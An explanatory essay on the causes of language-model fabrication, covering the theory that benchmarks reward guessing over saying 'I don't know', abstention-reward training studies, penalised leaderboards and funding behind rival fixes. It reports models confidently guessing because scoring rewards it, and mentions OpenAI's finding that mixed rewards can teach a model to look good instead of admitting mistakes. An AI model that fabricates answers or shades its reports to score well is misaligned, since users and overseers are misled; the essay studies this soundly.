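According to the test-scoring explanation, models make things up because a guess might earn a point on most benchmarks, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Developers choose between models by their scores, so they favour the ones that guess. The fix is to change the scoring, which requires no new data or architecture, but many organisations would have to agree on it.

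The argument developed over three papers. In 2024, Kalai and Vempala gave a proof that pretraining alone should produce some fabrication. A September 2025 OpenAI preprint by Kalai and colleagues extended the proof and added the claim that models guess because tests reward guessing. The final version appeared in Nature in April 2026, with an experiment and a more detailed proposal for rewriting the tests.

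The preprint begins with a prompt that asked for Kalai's birthday and instructed the model to answer only if it knew. DeepSeek-V3 gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January in three attempts, but the correct date is in autumn.

### Facts that appear only once

Predicting text well is different from stating facts. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence saying a woman had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is working properly. But a program that writes such sentences from scratch will nearly always write false ones, even though people often post sentences like them.

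To work out how often this should happen, they used Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed. The chance that the next observation will be new is roughly the share of observations so far that are of something seen only once. Suppose a collection of text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those are the only mention of a person's birthday. Then about 20 percent of further mentions should be of people whose birthdays aren't in the collection.

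A calibrated model trained on this collection will imitate real text, so about 20 percent of its birthday statements will also be about people whose birthdays it has never seen. Nearly all of those statements will be false. The share of facts that appear exactly once is called the singleton rate, and the theorem is roughly

fabrication rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration

with two further corrections that are small when the training set is large and false statements far outnumber true ones.

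The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each document states at most one fact, and that nobody prompts the model. As *Innovation* (2026) points out, it also defines a fact as whatever the source of the documents contains. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore be hallucinating if it stated something true that Wikipedia leaves out.

### Why writing is harder than marking

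The preprint's more general proof covers prompts and abstention. It rests on the idea that producing a valid answer is at least as hard as recognizing one. Imagine a quiz in which half the statements are valid ones from real text and half are errors picked at random. The model marks a statement as valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

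err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's own output that is wrong, err_iiv is the share of the quiz it marks wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing the share of the model's output made up of statements above the cut-off with the share of real text made up of them.

Both ways of failing the quiz lead to the factor of 2. If the model accepts a false statement, that statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the quiz but more than 1/|E| of what the model writes, which is at least twice as much. The model can also reject valid statements. Suppose those make up 40 percent of real text, and so 20 percent of the quiz. If the model is calibrated, about 40 percent of its own output also falls below the cut-off. Valid statements can account for very little of that output, because there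 are only |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be errors.

This explains why pretrained models rarely misspell words but often get birthdays wrong. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to tell valid spellings from invalid ones, but no pattern links a person's name to their birthday.

A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, but this doesn't contradict the theorem. Real text rarely consists of that phrase, so the model has a large δ. Kalai and colleagues say that an assistant that doesn't hallucinate should be poorly calibrated in this sense.

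For facts with no pattern, the singleton rate (sr) returns:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples. For birthdays and a calibrated model, the corrections subtract about 2 percentage points from the singleton rate with 100 million examples, but about 12 with one million. The bound can't be raised much, because Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate is no higher than about the singleton rate.

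### Testing the singleton rate

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the theory on data with a controlled singleton rate. The first experiment trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing actors, director, genre and year. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100 percent, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0 to about 50 percent. The bound allows the false share to rise more slowly than the singleton rate because miscalibration rose too.

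They then trained small T5 and GPT-2 models on invented biographies, and again found more fabrication when more of the facts were singletons. They also deliberately made models less calibrated by repeating some of the training examples. Repeating 5 percent of the biographies ten times near the end of training cut fabrication by about 40 percent in the smallest T5 model. But in the GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current assistants, late repetition increased fabrication, while early repetition reduced it by 8 to 10 percent.

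These results are stronger evidence for the theory than for repetition as a remedy. Miao and Kearns measured fabrication in text the models generated without being asked a question, so a model could improve by writing mostly about the people it had learned most about. It can't do that when a user asks about somebody obscure. The study is also less independent than it looks, because Kalai and Vempala reviewed it for the journal.

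### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Post-training could in principle remove these errors by teaching models to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring discourages abstaining. If only right answers earn a point, a model that is right with probability p earns p points on average by guessing and zero by abstaining. Even a random guess at a birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point. Guessing also scores better than abstaining for assistants with retrieval when the search finds nothing useful.

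They later repeated OpenAI's SimpleQA comparison of o4-mini with a small GPT-5 model, and added a condition in which they told each model that only correct answers would earn credit and that it should make its best guess. The last two columns show the results for that condition.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini, told to guess | o4-mini, told to guess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% | 21.8% | 20.2% |
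| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% | 76.7% | 79.3% |
| Abstained | 63.2% | 2.6% | 1.5% | 0.4% |

Once both models guess, GPT-5-mini comes out slightly ahead, so it had lost on plain accuracy only because it abstained.

To see how common this scoring is, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks from prominent leaderboards. Nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers out of ten. Under its instructions, a response that doesn't help scores 3 or 4 and a fair one with hallucinations scores 5 or 6, so a made-up answer can score higher than "I don't know".

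Several of the ten benchmarks test mathematics, programming or following instructions, where a failed attempt often does little harm. The count therefore overstates how directly the benchmarks reward made-up facts. But abstention scores poorly even in research on hallucination, where Kim and colleagues found that existing detectors flagged expressions of uncertainty more often than confident errors.

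A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If an error costs L points, answering is better than abstaining when

p − L(1 − p) > 0, or p > L/(1 + L)

With a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, a model should answer only if it is more than 50 percent confident. Penalties of 3 and 9 raise the threshold to 75 and 90 percent. (The preprint mistakenly gives 2 as the penalty for 75 percent.) The American SAT used to deduct a quarter of a point for a wrong answer, which puts the threshold at 20 percent, the same as the chance of guessing right among five options.

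Researchers had long penalized wrong answers, but usually without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", questions that state how the answer will be scored. When the penalty is hidden, a low one favors models that guess often and a high one favors models that often decline to answer, so developers can keep arguing about which penalty is fair. When the penalty is stated, a single model can do best at every level by answering only when its confidence is high enough for that penalty. Kalai and colleagues want open rubrics in the main benchmarks because developers can ignore a separate hallucination test.

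### An experiment with four assistants

For the Nature paper, Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would make a known fix more attractive to developers. They gave SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The fix was a consistency check, in which the model answers a question twice, gives the first answer if it judges that the two agree, and otherwise abstains.

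These are the results when the questions didn't mention scoring. The error rates follow from the published scores.

| | Right | Right, with check | Wrong | Wrong, with check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors in three of the models and a third in Claude. But it lowered accuracy in all four, so a developer who wanted to top an accuracy leaderboard would leave it out.

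With an open rubric, the check improved every model's score at all four penalties tested (0, 1, 3 and 9). With a penalty of 1 stated in the questions, for example, Gemini's score rose from 0.46 to 0.55 and GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30.

The result for a penalty of zero is less impressive than it sounds, because it comes from a different method. A model told never to abstain can't use the check in its original form, so the researchers had it pick the better of its two answers, and there is no reason for that to lower accuracy. The check also helped when the model wasn't told the penalty. With a penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28, a bigger gain than when the penalty was stated.

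Without any check, stating the penalty raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok's from 0.02 to 0.22, so these models could hold back some of their bad guesses when told that errors would be penalized. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models still guessed far too often. Without the check, they scored below zero and would have done better by abstaining on every question.

A model can abstain more often and still ignore the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) separates the two by giving open models a candidate answer and the probability that it is correct, then asking whether they would give the answer or abstain. Because the probability is supplied, a model's failure on this test can't be explained by poor knowledge of its own confidence. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) told 11 leading models that they would lose 100 points for a wrong answer. Under that penalty,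 a model should answer only if it is more than 99 percent sure.

The experiment with four assistants shows which choice a scoreboard would favor. Nobody trained a model under the new scoring, so the experiment can't show that changing the benchmarks would make models fabricate less.

### Rewarding abstention in training

Other researchers have tested part of that link by changing the rewards used in training. The clearest comparison comes from Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, who trained copies of the same model with two different rewards. One gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. The other gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. These are Llama-3.1-8B's average results on four sets of questions, answered without retrieval:

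| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before this training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Reward that spares abstention | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The method has the model write several responses to each question, then favors those that score above the group's average. Suppose one response is made up and another is "I don't know". Under the right-or-wrong reward, both get −1, so training doesn't favor either one over the other. Under the other reward, "I don't know" scores higher. The advantage persisted with retrieval. On one set of questions with documents supplied, the other reward cut wrong answers from 43.5 to 19.4 percent, while right answers rose from 48.8 to 56.6 percent.

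This is good evidence that rewarding only right answers teaches models to guess. Getting the right amount of abstention is harder. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with the same rewards of +1, 0 and −1. The model abstained on 83 percent of a set of real search queries and got only 12 percent right. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, the same model had abstained on about 52 percent of those queries, so the details of training evidently matter a lot.

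Early in training, many groups of sampled responses contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstaining scores highest in these groups, so the model may start abstaining on everything before it has learned which questions it can answer. Gao and colleagues call this an "abstention trap". Their method rewards abstention only if none of the sampled responses was right, and penalizes it otherwise. Llama-3.1-8B trained this way got 42.7 percent right and 16.7 percent wrong, while a copy trained only for accuracy got 56.3 percent right and 43.7 percent wrong. The model trained to abstain would therefore still score nearly 14 points lower on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers.

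*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model may not recover from the trap. If a model answers with probability a, the training signal that adjusts its willingness to answer is multiplied by a(1 − a). That factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but only about 0.01 when it answers 1 percent of the time. Training normally also pulls the model back toward its original behavior, but this pull shrinks by the same factor. So once a model has nearly stopped answering, very little can make it start again.

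They also found that a common training method can cancel the effect of making the penalty for wrong answers larger. If a group of responses contains one wrong answer and many abstentions, the method rescales the scores by their spread, so a penalty of 4.5 has the same effect as a penalty of 1. The model then learns to answer when it is 50 percent confident, although a penalty of 4.5 should make it wait until it is 82 percent confident.

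The collapse happens only if answering every question would lose points on average, which is when a penalty is most needed. Che and colleagues' proof doesn't fully cover ordinary language models, but they saw the collapse in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Within ten training steps, it stopped answering questions it could still solve. A larger model eventually started answering again, though they ran that test only once. They recommend training models to answer every question and rewarding them for reporting their confidence accurately. Software can then hide any answer with confidence below the threshold.

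Results elsewhere are similarly uneven. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a reward for abstaining on multiple-choice medical questions cut Qwen-3-4B's wrong answers from 32.5 to 10.3 percent. The same reward made a smaller model, Granite-3.3-2B, abstain on every question. The method didn't work on open-ended questions, because the model said "I don't know" so rarely that there were almost no abstentions to reward.

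*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains models that search for information, and varies the reward for abstaining by question. That reward is one minus the model's estimated chance of being right, so if the chance is 30 percent, abstaining earns 0.7 and answering earns 0.3 on average. A further adjustment applies when the model abstains too much or too little.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) rewarded abstaining as much as a right answer. A perfectly rational model would therefore abstain on every question, but Qwen3-8B abstained on only 55.2 percent of questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions. Its accuracy fell by less than 15 percent in relative terms. According to the paper, training changes a model's behavior as little as it can, so the model kept the answers it was sure of. The threshold formula describes an ideal test-taker, and the results of real training can differ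 from that ideal in helpful or harmful ways.

A model trained with any of these rewards learns a single attitude to risk, but open rubrics require a model that adjusts to whatever penalty is stated in the question. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports some success on competition mathematics. Its models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, and at a threshold of zero they were about as accurate as a model trained only to answer correctly. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that an earlier attempt failed to teach different behavior for different thresholds, and proposes another method.

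These studies do fairly well on the three checks. Wei and colleagues cite the test-scoring explanation, and a researcher who blamed missing knowledge would have added documents instead. The studies are weakest on timing, because *TruthRL* came out in the same month as the OpenAI preprint, and much of the work was probably under way before the preprint appeared. The later studies had more time to be influenced by it. Most of the models were also small, with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

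### Has the scoring changed?

The most prominent benchmark to penalize guessing is AA-Omniscience, which the testing company Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). A right answer scores +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0, and the total runs from −100 to 100. In its launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Artificial Analysis argued, much as Kalai and colleagues had two months earlier, that scoring without a penalty encourages models and the companies training them to attempt every question.

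Early scores were low. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models scored above zero, and that Gemini 3 Pro led with 13. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 67, a big improvement, especially since the company removed questions that had become too easy.

However, most of the 67 points come from knowing more. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79 percent of the questions correctly. A model with that accuracy would score 58 even if it guessed wrongly on all the other questions, so abstaining accounts for only 9 points.

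The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It isn't the share of all answers that are false. Artificial Analysis defines it as

wrong / (wrong + partly right + abstained)

so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a right one. Claude Fable 5.2's scores imply that it is wrong on about 12 percent of the questions, and abstains or is only partly right on about 9 percent. That makes its hallucination rate about 57 percent, although only about 13 percent of its right and wrong answers are wrong. The most accurate model available still guesses more often than it abstains.

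On the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4 percent. The tiny model LFM3-1.7B is third, at 8 percent. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, another tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1 percent. A model that knows very little can get a low rate by declining to answer nearly every question, so the rate means little without the model's accuracy. At another point in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57 percent, and Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17 percent.

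The penalty of 1 is also too mild for questions about drug doses, because it encourages a model to answer whenever it is more than 50 percent sure. With a penalty of 9, Claude Fable 5.2's current answers would score about 79 − 9 × 12, or −29, which is worse than the 0 it would get for abstaining on every question. The model might well abstain more if it knew about the penalty.

Kalai and colleagues wanted changes to the main scoreboards, and some have been made. The company behind AA-Omniscience added that benchmark to version 4.0 of its overall Intelligence Index and dropped MMLU-Pro, one of the nine benchmarks that gave no credit for abstaining. The company's version of a legal benchmark from Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, now gives no credit to work containing a material hallucination. Kalai and colleagues also point to Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which uses a "net score"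 that subtracts wrong answers from right ones.

These penalties are not the open rubrics in the main benchmarks that the Nature paper calls for. Accuracy also remains a common headline measure. Kalai and colleagues note that Google used accuracy as its headline measure for SimpleQA when it announced Gemini 3, against the intentions of the test's designers.

### Is it only an incentive problem?

According to the Nature paper's own theorem, a calibrated model trained to imitate text will get unrepeated facts wrong, however anyone later scores it. That seems fairly inherent to pretrained models, so it is hard to accept without qualification the paper's claim that hallucination is an unintended result of training and evaluation "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency". Incentives might still explain why the problem persists in finished assistants, which could abstain.

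Training studies show that rewarding only right answers makes models guess, but public benchmarks aren't training rewards. OpenAI concedes in its announcement of the preprint by Kalai and colleagues that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The argument holds only if developers choose data, methods and models that do well on accuracy leaderboards. That is plausible, and people at OpenAI are well placed to know, but the papers include no records of such decisions.

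Differences between companies suggest that developers can reduce guessing without waiting for the leaderboards to change. In November 2025, all the major developers faced the same leaderboards, yet Artificial Analysis put Claude 4.5 Haiku's hallucination rate at 26 or 28 percent (the announcement gives both numbers) and those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at more than three times that. OpenAI itself, before it published the preprint, had released a small GPT-5 model that abstained on half of the questions in SimpleQA.

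Another problem is that ordinary users don't state a penalty for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that tests without a stated rubric are closer to real use. A model could learn to abstain whenever a question includes a 3-point penalty and still guess in conversation. It would then look reliable on the benchmark but be no more reliable for someone asking about a birthday.

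Grading every answer as right, wrong or an abstention also overlooks answers that are imprecise but useful. When asked for Kalai's birthday, a model that knew only the season could have given a good reply with "sometime in autumn", but a grader looking for a date would probably mark it wrong or count it as an abstention. InfoQ's *OpenAI Study Investigates the Causes of LLM Hallucinations and Potential Solutions* (2025) also reported disagreement over what hallucinations are, which matters because a scoring rule can only penalize the errors its designers decide to count.

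## Did money and research effort follow the explanations?

Changing how benchmarks score answers costs little, but nobody makes money from it. Other fixes for fabrication became products, and investors have put hundreds of millions of dollars into the companies that sell them. These companies and their backers had to announce what the money was for, so there is a dated record of the explanations they gave. The announcements were also advertisements, so they are better evidence of what sounded convincing at the time than of what anyone believed.

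### One database, three problems

Retrieval systems usually keep their embeddings in a vector database. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, investors funded four companies that make these databases: $100 million went to Pinecone, $50 million to Weaviate, $18 million to Chroma and $7.5 million to Qdrant.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led Pinecone's funding round and published its reasons. In *Investing in Pinecone*, Levine, Talluri and Bornstein (2023) described the problem under the heading "LLMs hallucinate and are stateless". (A stateless model keeps nothing from one request to the next.) They said the cause was often that "the information the user needs is simply not in the training set", so developers should supply it from a database. They considered training the model further, but thought it too expensive and inflexible.

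Their example only partly supports this. A model asked for Apple's gross margin in the last quarter subtracts costs of $25 billion from revenue of $95 billion and gets $63 billion. The revenue figure is wrong because the model's data is out of date, and a database containing Apple's latest report would fix that. But the subtraction is also wrong, since 95 minus 25 is 70, and the database wouldn't fix that error.

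The funders cited the missing-knowledge explanation, which came before their investment, since Facebook's researchers had argued for retrieval in 2020. But the database had already attracted money for other reasons. The dates and sums of the three rounds come from Globes' *AI co Pinecone raises $100m at $750m valuation*, and the last column comes from the announcements.

| Date | Sum | Lead investor | Problem the database would solve |
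| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2021 | $10 million | Wing Venture Capital | Companies struggle to store and search embeddings. |
| March 2022 | $28 million | Menlo Ventures | Keyword search misses what users mean. |
| April 2023 | $100 million | Andreessen Horowitz | Language models hallucinate and forget. |

When Pinecone launched its database, it suggested using it for shopping recommendations, fraud detection and face recognition. In the second announcement, Pinecone (2022) said that search was "in desperate need of modernization". Neither announcement mentions false answers from language models. Edo Liberty had founded the company in 2019, so the explanation can't have shaped the database, though it may well have helped Pinecone sell it.

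Even in 2023, Andreessen Horowitz had a simpler reason to invest in Pinecone, whose paying customers had grown eightfold in three months, to about 1,600. Some presumably wanted a chatbot that could remember earlier conversations, which would have required a database even if the model never made anything up. In a letter Pinecone published about the round, its founder wrote about growth and "Long Term Memory for AI" but didn't mention fabrication. VentureBeat did, reporting that Pinecone helps engineers connect chatbots to company data so that the chatbots give the right answer and don't hallucinate.

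### A company built on a research paper

Contextual AI more plausibly started from the problem of hallucination. Douwe Kiela, who founded it with Amanpreet Singh, was on the Facebook team that published the 2020 paper on retrieval, which described hallucination as a weakness of language models two years before ChatGPT's release. Newcomer's *Former Facebook Research Scientists Raise $20 Million Seed Round* reports that the company was building on that work.

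In June 2023, Contextual AI announced $20 million in seed funding and listed five problems it would solve. Hallucination came first, followed by attribution (knowing where an answer came from), compliance, customization and data privacy. The announcement says that models make up information "with very high confidence" but gives no cause, so it is consistent with explanations that blame lossy memory, missing knowledge or post-training.

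The other four problems are good reasons to use retrieval, whatever causes fabrication. If a customer asks a company to delete their data, the company can remove a document from an index, but it cannot easily remove the same information from a model's weights. *Bringing Context to Enterprise AI*, in which the lead investor, Bain Capital Ventures, explained its decision, also stresses security and how well AI fits into employees' work. So Contextual AI does well on timing but poorly on the most important check, because its backers could have chosen the same product while believing almost any explanation of fabrication.

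The company raised another $80 million in August 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Contextual AI nabs $80M for its ‘RAG 2.0’ platform* (2024). Google Cloud's *Contextual AI* reports that the company now trains Meta's Llama models further to reduce hallucination, in addition to adding documents to a prompt. This suggests that lacking the right document is not the only reason models hallucinate.

### A billion dollars for world models

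Judging by LeCun's speeches, his new company, AMI, looks like a bet against the design of language models. In the 2024 lecture, he said that these models "cannot be made factual", and PPC Land reports that he used the same words at a seminar in New York in September 2025, two months before he told Meta he was leaving. AMI is now developing the architecture he offered as an alternative.

By contrast, AMI Labs' pitch to investors never mentions hallucination. *Enabling the Next AI Revolution* (2025), a confidential slide deck from December that sought €500 million, says language models don't understand the physical world, lack persistent memory, and can't really reason or plan. It lists "acting as giant memory and retrieval systems" among the things current AI does well. Its closest reference to fabrication is a promise that AMI's systems will have a persistent memory, including for facts.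 The proposed uses are in factories, robots, wearable devices and office workflows, and the money would help train models on more than 100 million videos.

That month Fortune (2025) reported that the company was in talks to raise money at a valuation of roughly $3.5 billion. Cathay Capital's *Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) is Enabling the Next AI Revolution* (2026) announced in March that the company had raised $1.03 billion at that valuation. The announcement promises "reliable" systems that can predict the consequences of their actions, and again doesn't mention false statements.

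World models do worse on the three checks than LeCun's speeches would suggest, because the people raising and investing the money didn't cite fabrication as a reason. LeCun had reasons besides fabrication from the start. In the abstract of his 2022 paper on the architecture, reproduced by Benzon, he asks how machines could learn as efficiently as people and animals, and how they could reason and plan. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun lists three limitations of language models. They try to predict details that nobody can predict, they have no world model to plan with, and experts can't write training answers for every possible question. The last limitation leads to "nonsense" on unfamiliar questions, which is close to the post-training explanation.

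One of AMI's partners did make the causal claim. Nabla (2025), which makes an AI assistant for doctors, called hallucinations one of the "structural constraints" of language models when it announced that it would get early access to AMI's technology. But Nabla isn't independent of AMI. LeCun had invested in Nabla, its chief executive was leaving to run AMI, and two of its investors went on to co-lead AMI's funding round. Nabla also expects world models to complement language models, so a language model may still write the doctor's notes and could make things up in them.

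### Companies that sell proofs

Harmonic is stronger evidence of a link between the faulty-design explanation and funding. Tudor Achim and Vlad Tenev founded the company in 2023 to build a system that does mathematics in the proof-checking language Lean. It raised $75 million in September 2024, $100 million in July 2025 and $120 million that November. When Harmonic released its Aristotle chatbot in 2025, Achim told TechCrunch that the chatbot was guaranteed not to hallucinate in the quantitative subjects it supports.

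Harmonic cites fabrication directly, and the argument that neural networks need symbolic reasoning is much older than the company. Someone who blamed missing knowledge would have built a library of theorems instead, and someone who blamed test scoring would have taught the model to abstain. But a prover whose work must always be checked is also a good way to do mathematics, so Harmonic's investors could have wanted a machine that solves hard problems and seen the absence of hallucination as a bonus.

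Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells something similar to ordinary companies. Its Automated Reasoning checks, which it previewed in December 2024, turn a policy document into logical rules and test a chatbot's answers against them. AWS advertised the checks as a way to prevent factual errors from hallucination. This was another new use for an existing technique, since Amazon had already spent years using the same kind of mathematics to verify its own security settings.

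Public funders have supported related work for other reasons. In 2022, DARPA, the US military's research agency, started Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning, a program that combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning to make autonomous systems more trustworthy. Britain's research agency ARIA put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, which aims to prove mathematically that an AI system running something like a power grid will stay within safe limits. Both programs suit people who distrust purely neural systems, but the agencies worried much more about dangerous actions than about invented facts.

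A grant can also pay for a fix its funder didn't foresee. Before ChatGPT existed, Yarin Gal, who helped develop the semantic-entropy test, won a British government fellowship to work on neural networks that represent their own uncertainty. That research had an obvious use once chatbots started to make things up. It would be hard to say how much public money each explanation has attracted, because grant databases list titles and sums but seldom the cause an applicant blamed.

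### Why adding up the sums is misleading

Funding totals are weak evidence of which explanation investors believe, because they depend heavily on one company. AMI and Harmonic, whose fixes target faulty design, together raised about $1.3 billion, against $200 million from 2023 onward for Pinecone and Contextual AI, whose fixes target missing knowledge. That ratio of more than six to one drops to about 1.5 to one without AMI, whose pitch didn't mention fabrication.

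Contextual AI and AMI also share investors. Greycroft led Contextual AI's second round and co-led a round for AMI. Jeff Bezos's investment firm invested in both companies, as did Nvidia, which sells chips to nearly everyone in the industry. A venture fund doesn't have to decide which explanation is right, because it can back several rival fixes and needs only a few to pay off.

Venture capital figures also leave out the largest spenders. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish what they spend on improving factual accuracy, let alone how they divide it between search, post-training and better data. The cost of teaching a model to abstain is part of the cost of training it, so companies don't announce it separately.

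### What the laboratories did about abstention

We have to judge the laboratories by what they released and when. After OpenAI published its argument about test scoring in September 2025, Artificial Analysis and Anthropic both reported scores that penalize wrong answers. A developer who thought missing knowledge was the only problem would have had little reason to change the scoring.

The case is weaker for training, because laboratories were already working on getting models to express uncertainty before the scoring argument was published. In November 2023, Hanning Zhang and colleagues published a method for training models to say "I don't know". The first version of OpenAI's published rules for its models, from May 2024, included an instruction to express uncertainty, and Meta had used refusals in training Llama 3 by July 2024. OpenAI's small GPT-5 model, which often declined to answer,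 came out a month before the scoring argument. The argument may still have encouraged more of this work.

Rewarding abstention in training also fits two explanations equally well. A developer might do it because tests reward guessing or because earlier post-training taught the model to sound sure. The same is true of an experiment that OpenAI described in December 2025. A version of GPT-5 wrote a "confession" after each answer, reporting whether it had followed its instructions, and training rewarded the confession only for honesty. OpenAI argued that a reward that mixes many goals can teach a model to look good instead of admitting a mistake, but this argument is not specific to benchmarks.

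### Can one count the papers?

Another way to measure research effort is to count papers on each type of fix, and surveys give some idea of those counts. Lamba and colleagues coded ten earlier surveys, nine of which discuss fixes. All nine include changes to data and changes made when the model answers, but only seven include changes to training. Training fixes thus got somewhat less attention, although the coding doesn't show how many such fixes each survey discusses.

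Stages are also a poor guide to explanations. Retrieval brings in new data while the model is answering, so it could reasonably go in either category. One of the ten surveys, by Tonmoy and colleagues (January 2024), covers more than thirty techniques and classifies retrieval as a kind of prompt engineering. Anyone who counted papers by its main headings would conclude that researchers were mostly interested in writing better prompts.

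Missing papers can change the answer too. Suppose half of the 30 articles Lamba and colleagues kept had been about retrieval. Including the 58 articles whose full text they couldn't get could have put that share anywhere from 17 to 83 percent. Lamba and colleagues chose papers as examples of each technique and don't present their selection as a full catalog, so the number of papers on a technique doesn't measure how much work researchers have done on it.

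A more complete count would help with the timing check by showing when interest in a fix rose. If papers on abstention had been rare until September 2025 and common afterward, the scoring argument would be a plausible reason. But a count can't show why people wrote the papers. A university group can test retrieval on a rented model for a modest sum, but it can't pretrain a competitor to GPT-5. Limited budgets are probably also why most published experiments on rewarding abstention used small models. A count would also miss any laboratory that put a large team on a fix and published nothing.

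Kim and colleagues' audit comes closest to a count by explanation, because it counted the papers that concluded models need outside knowledge. Researchers could extend it by recording which cause each paper names, whether the paper tests that cause against a rival, and whether its proposed fix would also make sense if the rival were correct. This would answer the question, but it would take much longer than counting keywords.

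### When the fix picks the explanation

A fix can also come first, and somebody then picks the explanation that makes it look necessary. Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen described how this happens in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (1972). In their model, problems, solutions, people and occasions for making a decision move through an organization more or less independently. A decision depends on which of them happen to come together, as if people had thrown them into the same can. Their example was a computer bought for the payroll department, which they called "an answer actively looking for a question".

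They also simulated the model on a computer and found that solving problems was not the most common way of making a decision. Often the organization decided before any problem was attached to the choice, or after the problems had moved to another choice. A company could similarly buy a retrieval system because it had an AI budget to spend that quarter, and never measure whether its chatbot made things up less often.

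Pinecone fits the garbage can model well. Its database already existed when ChatGPT's false answers became a famous problem, and in early 2023 many companies were deciding how to spend money on AI. Contextual AI fits less well, because the Facebook researchers had connected retrieval with hallucination from the beginning. The model is loose enough to fit nearly any decision in hindsight, so the difference between the two cases is more informative than Pinecone's fit.

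Training material for cloud computing shows how a product can lead to a particular diagnosis of a model's errors. *Why AI models make things up, and what actually helps* (Corran, 2026) prepares readers for an AWS certificate in AI, though AWS did not write or endorse it. The guide sensibly calls retrieval the "usual right answer" when a model doesn't know a company's current or private information, and names the AWS product that provides it. But it also tells readers to treat phrases in an exam question such as "invents details" or "cites sources that do not exist" as clues that point to grounding the model in documents. Those phrases describe symptoms, and a model may invent details even when it has been given the right document.

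In the guide's practice question, a support chatbot describes refund rules that aren't in the company's policy. The options are raising the temperature, retrieval, training a new model from scratch and shortening the prompt. Retrieval is obviously the best of these, but the question doesn't specify whether the chatbot had already seen the policy, and none of the options is to make the chatbot say when it doesn't know. The question also asks for the solution with "the least ongoing effort", so a reader could choose retrieval just because it is convenient, without any theory of what went wrong.

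But the same guide recommends telling the model to admit when it doesn't know, and warns against expecting a low temperature to eliminate hallucinations. AWS sells both retrieval and the Automated Reasoning checks, so its products address more than one diagnosis. That gives it less reason to insist on one explanation than a company with a single product would have.

Researchers can have the same incentive. *Do You Remember?* (Yu, Zheng and Yu, 2026) proposes a new kind of memory for models that process images, and describes hallucination as "an inherent property of lossy decompression rather than a defect". This lossy-memory explanation makes a better memory sound like the natural remedy.

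The order of presentation suggests that Yu and colleagues' explanation didn't lead them to their design. They began with the hypothesis that a language model's internal activity contains enough information to reconstruct an image the model has processed, but found that it contains almost none of that information. Four generations of memory designs then failed to learn anything useful, and one that updates only the most relevant parts of its memory succeeded. The researchers introduced the theory of compression afterward to "unify these findings". Their main results measure how accurately the system reproduces ten test images of faces, not how often it says something false.

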